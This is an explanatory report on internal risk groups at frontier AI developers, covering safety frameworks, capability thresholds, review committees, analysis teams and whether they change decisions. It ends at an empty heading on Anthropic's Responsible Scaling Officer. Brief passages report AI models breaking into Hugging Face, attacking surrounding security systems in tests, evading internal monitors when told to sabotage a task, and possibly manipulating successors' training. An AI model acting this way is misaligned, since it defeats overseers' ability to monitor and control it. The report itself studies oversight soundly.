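# Internal risk groups at companies that train frontier AI models: what they are for and whether they constrain decisions

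## What internal risk groups are, and what it means for one to constrain a decision

Companies that train the most capable AI models have internal risk groups, which are teams, committees or panels that study the harm those models could do and advise or rule on whether the company should go ahead with them. Some groups study the labour market, others test whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and a few can delay a launch.

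Frontier developers are companies with enough computing power to train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five that lead in capability. Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller companies also train their own models and publish policies on the dangers.

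Much of the structure of internal risk groups comes from banking, nuclear power and aviation, where companies have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into five stages: planning (deciding how much risk to accept), identification (finding what could go wrong), analysis (estimating how likely and how bad that would be), evaluation (comparing the estimate with the accepted limit) and mitigation (reducing the risk until it is within that limit). AI developers have adopted parts of this process, but they lack the long record of accidents that the older industries learned from. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, because the technology changes so fast. A reviewer at an AI company therefore often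 has weaker evidence than a reviewer at a nuclear reactor, and colleagues who disagree can fairly reply that nobody knows how large the risk is.

### The decisions at stake

A risk group can bear on five decisions, and only one of them, release, reliably happens in public.

Before that, the company decides whether to start a training run and, as results come in, whether to continue it. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

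The company also decides whether its own staff may use the model, which is called internal deployment. This can happen before a release or without one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a model used heavily inside an AI company would have the opportunity to manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets different precautions for each stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, behavioural tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

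The remaining two decisions, whom to sell to and what to publish about the dangers a developer finds, get less attention. Anthropic's policy assigns a named official to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with its safety rules. Anthropic also commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, but it may redact passages for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons.

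### Five kinds of group

The groups differ most in what they are allowed to do. An analysis group studies how AI affects society, the economy or relations between states, and reports its findings, but has no power over decisions. One example is the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up in March 2026.

A safety research team builds the tests that show what a model can do, and often the safeguards as well, so any power it has over decisions comes from the evidence it supplies. One example is Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities.

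Company rules require managers to consult a review body, or get its approval, before they train a model further, use it internally or release it. At OpenAI, the *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group.

The board of directors sits above management, and some boards have a safety committee that may have the power to delay a release. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) says oversees major model releases. Internal auditors also answer to the board. They check whether risk controls work and leave others to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Microsoft states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that the framework is subject to independent internal audit.

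Few companies describe the full set. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve developers from 0% (no mention of a practice) to 100% (an exemplary version of it). Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored 10% or less on board-level oversight of risk. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit but got only 50%, because its policy didn't make clear whether the auditors examine the risks from AI or only check that staff followed procedure.

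Some groups also don't fit neatly into one kind. Anthropic has moved its Frontier Red Team, which attacks models in the laboratory, into the Anthropic Institute, which also includes economists. Anthropic also gives much of a review body's work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy a model may proceed. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. Executives commonly decide after specialists make a recommendation, so a group usually gets its way by persuading someone more senior to drop a plan that person favoured.

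### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A review body usually takes its rules from a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve such policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine set conditions for halting a planned release, and eight set conditions for halting development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, legislators have since built on these documents, including in California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act.

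OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI has similar High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

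A threshold lets a risk group argue about whether a model has crossed a line, which is a narrower question than whether the model is too dangerous. Answering it still takes judgement. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was finding it harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the twelve companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and that the policies did not make clear who held a veto.

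### When a group constrains a decision

A group can be busy, well staffed and respected without altering anything its company does. To say that it constrained a decision is to make a stronger claim, with four parts:

1. The decision changed. The company did something other than what it had planned.
2. The change cost the company money, time or position against its rivals.
3. Evidence links the change to the group.
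4. Without the group, the company would have gone ahead.

The cost requirement excludes advice that any manager would gladly take. A company that fixes a flaw in an afternoon at no expense has learned something from its reviewers, but this doesn't show what the company would do if the fix cost a quarter's revenue.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on the first of the month but launches it on the fifteenth. In one version, reviewers find that users can get past the model's refusals by rewording a request, and they object in writing. The servers are ready and the advertising has begun, but managers hold the launch while engineers repair the safeguard. Sales start two weeks late, and a rival launches first. All four parts hold: the date moved, the delay was expensive, the written objection was the reason for it, and everything else was ready for a launch on the first.

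In the other version, a shipment of servers arrives late. The launch moves by the same two weeks at the same cost, but no risk group caused the delay. The reviewers may have used the two weeks for extra tests, so the company could truthfully describe the delay as time spent on safety. A newspaper reader could not tell the two launches apart. If the reviewers had objected while the servers were missing, the company's records would link the delay to the group, but the group still would not have constrained the decision, because the company could not have launched on the first anyway.

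Real cases have the same problem. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company's new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%. That is substantial, but we can't tell from the overhead alone whether a risk group demanded the monitoring or the company adopted it after a public embarrassment, without prompting from any group.

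The test doesn't measure whether the change was wise, since a group can delay a harmless product. It also requires strong evidence, so it will miss some real influence. For example, engineers who expect a hard review in March may build a better safeguard in January, at real expense, leaving no objection to find as evidence.

### Why outsiders seldom see the evidence

Most of the evidence that would settle such cases stays inside the company, even at Anthropic, whose procedure is among the more open ones on paper. Staff draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and, after their decision, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees receive the final report unredacted. The public receives a redacted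 version without the internal criticism, where an objection would be most likely to appear.

Successful objections tend to be invisible outside the company. If a reviewer persuades an engineer to fix a model before launch, the company publishes good test results for the fixed model. Outsiders may then be unable to distinguish a company whose reviewers win every argument early from one whose reviewers never object.

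Leaks tend to be about conflict. A researcher who resigns over an ignored warning has a story to tell and less reason to keep quiet, whereas one who won the argument still has a job and colleagues to protect. Companies' own accounts tend to be skewed the other way, because companies have a strong incentive to advertise their restraint. Sometimes outsiders cannot establish even the basic facts. Under OpenAI's first safety framework, its Preparedness team was responsible for researching and forecasting risks and reporting on them to the Safety Advisory Group. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained.

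Outsiders can learn only a little about a company's practices from its published promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have strong practices but thin documents, or detailed commitments that it does not keep, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits. Promises to do something in public are the exception, because anyone can see whether the company kept them. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them.

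Some companies have begun to give outsiders more access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would work on its premises to assess its models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessments concern the technology more than what managers did with a reviewer's memo. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but limits it to procedure. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote as he joined the Safety and Security Committee that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible but hard to apply to risk groups, because outsiders can verify a release date but seldom the reasons for it.

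### Three positions

There are roughly three views on what internal risk groups can achieve. The first is that they are worth having for what they learn, even if they never stop anything, because only the company building a model can study it before it is released. The second is that they can bind a company if they are given authority: a right to see the evidence, a veto, and direct access to directors who can overrule the chief executive. The third is that a company cannot restrain itself, because the executives a group is supposed to check can also override it, reassign its staff or rewrite its rules.

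The first and third views are compatible, since someone who doubts that companies can restrain themselves may still want the research. The second and third conflict, and the difference should be visible in what companies have done. If formal authority matters, changes of plan that require a substantial sacrifice should occur mostly at companies whose groups have formal powers. If self-restraint is an illusion, companies should give way to their reviewers mainly when they have little to lose, or when a regulator, a court or a scandal was already pressing them to do the same thing.

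## The case for a group in every developer that studies human and geopolitical effects

If internal risk groups are worth having for what they learn, then every frontier developer should have an analysis group. This would be a permanent staff of economists, social scientists, security specialists and engineers who study how the company's models will affect people's lives and relations between states. Its value would depend on what it found and who received the findings.

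The idea seems to have no single founding text. DeepMind came close in October 2017, when it set up a research unit called Ethics & Society to study the effects of AI and help the public anticipate them. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI gave part of the reasoning when it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with the technology's effects on society. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky included "threat assessment research" among the things AI companies could do to help, a narrower proposal that leaves out jobs and diplomacy. Anthropic had long argued that good safety research needs close contact with the most advanced models. In May 2026 it gave the fullest version of the idea by extending that argument to research on security, the economy and society (Anthropic, 2026).

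### Why the group would sit inside the company

A developer can study a model as soon as it works, which may be months before customers see it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, for example, and released it in March 2023. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects developers to use the most advanced future systems internally first. The gap may also grow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that a company with a model that speeds up AI research may not want to release it, because rivals could use it too.

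Developers also have records of what people do with their models. A hospital can find out how its own staff use AI, but only the developer can compare millions of users across occupations and countries. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of this data. Outside researchers can read the companies' analyses, which often cover what the companies chose to study, or use public datasets, which are skewed towards casual use.

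Governments mostly lack the early view and the data that developers have. A few have institutes that test some models before release, but a finance ministry planning for unemployment has to rely largely on what developers publish. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares the situation to the Cold War, when strategists needed technical information from nuclear scientists before they could understand deterrence.

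Finally, early knowledge is useful because a company can change a model more easily before launch than after it, and a government that hears of a coming shock a year ahead can prepare.

Most of this is hard to dispute, but it shows only that someone needs the company's information. A university team with the same access could do much of the work. The case for using employees is that they have more influence. Allan Dafoe, who leads Google DeepMind's work on frontier strategy and governance, made this case from experience on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had informally advised DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg while running an outside research centre. He said he joined because an insider better understands which decisions the company faces and can advise many more of the people who make them. He also argued that in a crisis, a lot depends on which ideas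 the people present already have.

That argument depends on leaders who listen and are free to act. Dafoe himself gave a reason to doubt that they are free. In the same interview, he said that technology opens a door, but "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others have to adopt it or lose ground. So even if an adviser is right and well liked, the company's leaders may think they have no choice but to go ahead.

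### The Anthropic Institute

The Anthropic Institute comes closest to the proposal. Anthropic launched it in March 2026 by merging three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI models; and Economic Research, which tracks the models' effects on jobs and the wider economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run Anthropic's public policy work for more than five years, took charge as Head of Public Benefit. Field reports in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the Institute started with about 30 people and that Clark expected the number to double every year.

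The founding hires show how broad the remit is. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who came from OpenAI, is responsible for connecting the economic research to model training, which gives the economists a way to influence decisions about what Anthropic builds.

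The research agenda has four parts: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and AI's role in its own development. Some of the questions are conventional, such as how people will become senior lawyers if AI does the work of junior ones. One of the stranger questions is whether AI companies could control the speed of adoption sector by sector, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. Another is what would serve as the equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis involving AI. The Institute notes that such a line might have to run between a company and a state. It also wants to design a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions. Axios' *Behind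 the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

The Institute's most informative publication so far, *When AI builds itself*, uses Anthropic's internal records to show how far AI has sped up the company's own work. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although according to the article, counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain.

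One of its experiments would have been impossible from outside the company. Researchers went through real working sessions and picked 129 moments when a colleague had chosen a poor next step. They showed models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the human's step was better. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of five months earlier. The researchers had deliberately chosen moments when the human did badly, so they repeated the test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

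In September 2026 Anthropic followed this with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. It included Anthropic's own figures.

These publications support the claim that a group inside a developer can tell the public things nobody else could. They are a weaker test of whether such a group is candid, because a finding that Claude makes engineers far more productive alarms some readers but advertises the product to others.

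### OpenAI's work on readiness and international security

OpenAI had a similar group earlier. Its AGI Readiness team, under Miles Brundage, advised the company on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team included economists, whom OpenAI moved elsewhere when it closed the team in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

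The company's most substantial geopolitical work came later, in a February 2026 paper by Pruet and colleagues. They interviewed senior figures in national security and listed the technical questions whose answers would most help governments. One is how much AI will speed up military science. If AI made research on undersea sensors progress ten times as fast by 2030, the field would advance by 2040 as much as it would have in a century at the old rate. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a nuclear deterrent depends on an enemy being unable to find them.

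Another question is whether AI's abilities rise smoothly as developers add computing power or jump at certain thresholds. To show why this matters, the paper uses an example of two countries, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or agree to maintain rough parity, while the other country can wait or attack the leader's AI programme before it succeeds.

Suppose the trailing country would lose C by attacking and L if the leader gained a decisive advantage, which has probability p. If an attack would certainly work, it looks worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. Say that C is 40. If AI improves gradually, L might be only 10, so waiting is better even if the country is certain to fall behind. If crossing a threshold would bring the leader overwhelming power, L might be 100, and an attack starts to look attractive once p passes 40%. The numbers are invented,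 but the reasoning is the paper's. The two cases differ in how capability depends on computing power, not in how aggressive either country is.

Pruet and colleagues give military planning as a case where a jump is plausible. Some moves look good at first but turn out badly several steps later. If the harm appears only after eight steps, a system that can reliably look seven steps ahead will miss it, while one that looks nine steps ahead can avoid the move or lure an opponent into it. A small improvement in planning would then greatly change what one side can do to the other.

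Developers have unusually good evidence on this question because they train models of different sizes and see what each can do. This is a real argument for employing people who know what the results would mean to a defence ministry. But publishing the results could be risky. A report that a threshold is near could give the trailing country a reason to attack, whereas a report that progress is gradual could calm it. The paper says it is hard to know when revealing secret capabilities makes conflict less likely. For some findings, a confidential briefing may therefore be safer than a public warning.

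More information may not be enough. One expert whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." In this expert's view, officials had heard the claims about AI but did not fully believe them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thought the main obstacle was military institutions' limited ability to absorb the technology. Other researchers have cited Pruet and colleagues' paper, including the Council on Foreign Relations, which quoted its estimate that private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

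### Google DeepMind's advisers and economists

Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind has combined analysis with safety work. He told 80,000 Hours that the team had three parts. Frontier safety tests models for dangerous abilities and forecasts when new abilities of this kind will appear. Frontier governance advises on norms and regulation. Frontier planning tries to anticipate what more powerful AI will bring and advises the company and the public accordingly. He said the team was small and relied on colleagues in technical safety, responsibility and policy.

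The company has since added economists. In April 2025 it advertised for a scientist to study the effects of AGI on fields including economics, law and education, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*. Business Today (2026) reported in January that the company was looking for a Chief AGI Economist to work on scarcity and the distribution of power and resources. In May it hired the economist Alex Imas as Director of AGI Economics, in Legg's team, according to Blockchain News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director*. Working for a co-founder should give Imas access to someone with influence, but it doesn't give him power over a launch.

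### What the findings have changed

The clearest early case of analysis changing a release is OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The company held back the full version because of concerns about misuse, and released progressively larger versions over nine months while staff studied the social effects. Clark and Brundage, who both worked there at the time, co-wrote the resulting report. But OpenAI had no commercial product built on GPT-2, so it had little to lose by delaying.

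More recent evidence is thinner. Anthropic writes in its agenda that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". Its examples are of two kinds, publishing data the company would otherwise keep to itself and changing how it releases technology. The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work, is an example of the first. For the second, Anthropic says analyses of cyber threats inform Project Glasswing, in which Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks.

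Glasswing is the stronger example, since it concerns how the company used a powerful model and not just what it published. Still, we can't tell from "feed into" what Anthropic would have done without the analyses. The Frontier Red Team, which existed before the merger and does technical testing, is also largely responsible for the Institute's research on cyber threats. So we can learn little from this example about whether research on jobs or diplomacy can change a launch.

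Anthropic's claims about its research on people are more general. *Societal Impacts* says that the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new tests and better products. That is plausible, since a team that finds Claude flattering its users can tell the engineers, who can train a less flattering model. But many such changes would also please customers, so the company would have had reason to make them anyway.

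Work by Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for managing extreme risks from its models. The team thereby changed the procedure the company uses to make later decisions. OpenAI's paper on international security was meant to help technology companies make responsible choices about design and deployment, but there is no public sign that it has changed a model or a release.

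The public record appears to contain no case in which research on employment, public opinion or relations between states led a developer to give up a valuable product or stop a training run. Some influence must be invisible, because successful objections are always hard to see. But ordinary obstacles inside companies also limit it. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 computing researchers at various companies about the possible harms of their own work. Whether they dealt with those harms depended partly on their relationship with product teams and on whether the company put innovation and speed first. Many also lacked the tools and support to do it. Findings about society have to reach the people building a product while they can still change it.

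### Publicity and unwelcome results

The main objection to analysis groups is that they end up serving the company's reputation. Without ordering anyone to lie, managers can fund the studies that make the company look thoughtful and delay the ones that make its products look harmful, until researchers learn which subjects cause trouble.

Clark has said openly that the research has commercial value. When the Institute opened, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and, by its own account, stood to lose at least hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Field asked whether the company could still afford long-term research. Clark replied that "People tend to buy trust", and that Anthropic saw safety research as a source of profit. This gives the company a reason to keep paying for the work even in a bad year, but a study that destroyed customers' trust would undermine part of the reason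 for funding it.

Field also asked what would happen when the Institute's results made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the founders shared a belief in disclosure, that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently agreed on its importance, and that the company's legal form let it pursue aims besides profit. These are reasons to trust particular people, but none of them is a rule that would let a researcher publish over a manager's objection. The Institute also depends on management for computing power. Anthropic allocates most of it week by week and has reserved no fixed share for the Institute.

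Google faced this problem in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the dangers of large language models. The paper covered the models' energy use, the biases they absorb from training text, and the risk that people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for complying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In December, Google ended her employment with immediate effect. Gebru said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

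Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended the decision by writing that the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline, when the company required two weeks. Missing references are a fair criticism, but the usual remedy is to add them, and the final version could have done so. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his submissions for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company.

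"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models. Google had failed to keep the argument from the public, partly because some of the authors worked at universities and Google could not give them orders. But it had shown its remaining researchers that they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome paper.

WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and, according to Gizmodo, joined METR. In a parting message, he told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing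 rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes", as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. On this view, the company should work on solutions as well as describe problems. Kwon did not tell staff to avoid difficult subjects. OpenAI also told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research.

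The evidence of suppression is weaker here than in Gebru's case. The sources were anonymous, and the public accounts do not identify a finished paper that OpenAI blocked. The month Cunningham left, the company published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which Cunningham co-wrote, but the complaint was about research on harm, not usage. When Brundage left a year earlier, he gave a related reason. He accepted that a company needs some limits on what its staff publish, but the limits had become too much for him. Kwon's position also has a drawback that he did not address. A researcher who must pair each problem with a solution will publish late, or never, on problems that nobody knows how to solve, which are the ones the public most needs to be warned about.

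One response is to give data or funding to outside researchers. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it independently. The company has also committed $200 million to outside research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects, according to *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Anthropic's managers can't fire these researchers for an unwelcome result, but the company still controls access to the data.

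Outsiders also face limits on what they can publish. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might have helped rival developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says so on its first page, under an agreement that let METR disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Employees who publish through their own company seldom have a similar right.

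## The case for groups with formal authority over training and release

Managers can ignore an analysis group because no rule gives it a role in the decision. Advocates of formal authority therefore argue that a group needs a written right to see the evidence and deliver a verdict before the company trains a model further or releases it, and preferably the right to block either step.

### Why write the rules in advance

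One argument for formal authority is that its rules can be written long before a launch. In the last weeks before a launch, everyone knows what the company would lose by delaying, while the harm a delay might prevent is uncertain. People who write a rule a year earlier don't know which product it will hold up, so they have less reason to want a particular answer. Once the rule exists, leaders who are impatient to launch have to meet it, change it or break it. Any of these is harder than ignoring an adviser, which they can sometimes do without consequences.

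Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing its safety goals. Safety work often needs help, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the company, and can conflict with commercial priorities. Anthropic hopes public goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes this work harder to postpone, and it counts this effect among the successes of its earlier policies.

The other argument is that a formal group makes it easier to establish who was responsible for a decision. If twenty people discuss a launch and nobody has the job of objecting, it is hard to tell afterwards who knew about a danger. A named group that must put its advice in writing leaves a record of what it recommended and who decided against it.

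Written rules also make small failures visible. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The three-day delay was trivial, but Anthropic could report it only because the policy set a deadline.

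Companies could adopt much of this without waiting for better science. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer copying the best existing practice on every point of risk governance would score 75%, while the median developer scored 20%, the widest gap in any area they assessed. They suggest the gap may be wider because governance has precedents in other industries, while AI risk analysis still needs new methods.

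The argument about timing is weaker if nobody can write a precise rule. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its current policy therefore calls for a strong argument that the model is safe, and Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what a good argument is. How much such a rule constrains a company depends on who judges the argument.

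### OpenAI's route from test results to a decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, shows how the process is meant to work. The rules are in the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The process begins with automated tests, each with a score that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test asked 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. The warning score was 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile would achieve, and Astra scored 56%. Another test asked 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI makes this adjustment because a model trained to decline dangerous questions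 can look less capable than it is. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests of this kind, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry.

Experts also assessed Astra's cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI also reported that Astra had gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

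Staff put the automated results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees that OpenAI created in December 2023. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. It considers the scores but isn't bound by them. Some of the marks are also rough. OpenAI set those for three new tests of whether Astra was Critical in biology using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls this approach preliminary.

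If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what protects against each route, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra illustrates the judgement involved. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task.

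The group has to judge whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, because OpenAI's framework sets no refusal rate that is good enough for every model. The group can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI also expects it to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

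The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can accept any remaining risk and act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has final say within the group. The framework does not name the members or chair. When the framework came out, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the group was working under Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI employee.

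The group has some power of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI system could cause severe harm, and it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a particular model. It can therefore require a review, but the chief executive decides what to do about the result.

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive decides. The board can reverse that decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management.

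Outsiders can't confirm that Astra followed this route. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote that "we" had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On September 1, it wrote that "we" believed Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI paused or delayed parts of Astra's development between the two announcements, but neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board committee.

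OpenAI should have a fuller internal record, because it promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. So the people who can trace responsibility under the framework are mainly employees.

It is also less clear than it was who prepares the evidence, given the conflicting accounts of whether the Preparedness team still exists.

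### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Carrier Management (2024) reported that when OpenAI set up the board committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman; the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and the head of security, Matt Knight. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safety practices, so some members were assessing work they managed.

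OpenAI changed the membership that September. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All four were non-executive directors of OpenAI.

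Paul Christiano joined in 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He has the technical knowledge to question a safety report in detail, which few company directors have. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his role as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

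The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and oversees safety and security at both. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company board's meetings and see the information it receives on AI safety, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The extent of the committee's own power is somewhat unclear. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) described a panel with the authority to halt a release it finds unsafe, but Kolter told O'Brien, more mildly, that the committee could "request delays" until the company had put certain protections in place. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the committee the power to review decisions and the board the power to reverse them. The difference would matter in a dispute because management could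 refuse a request to delay a release, but not an order.

O'Brien also asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality is useful, since directors may speak more freely in private and some of what they discuss could help an attacker. But an answer to O'Brien's question would not have to reveal a vulnerability or even identify a model.

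Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He thought OpenAI's commitments could be very important if directors took them seriously, but could also turn out to have little effect in practice, and that outsiders did not yet know which.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

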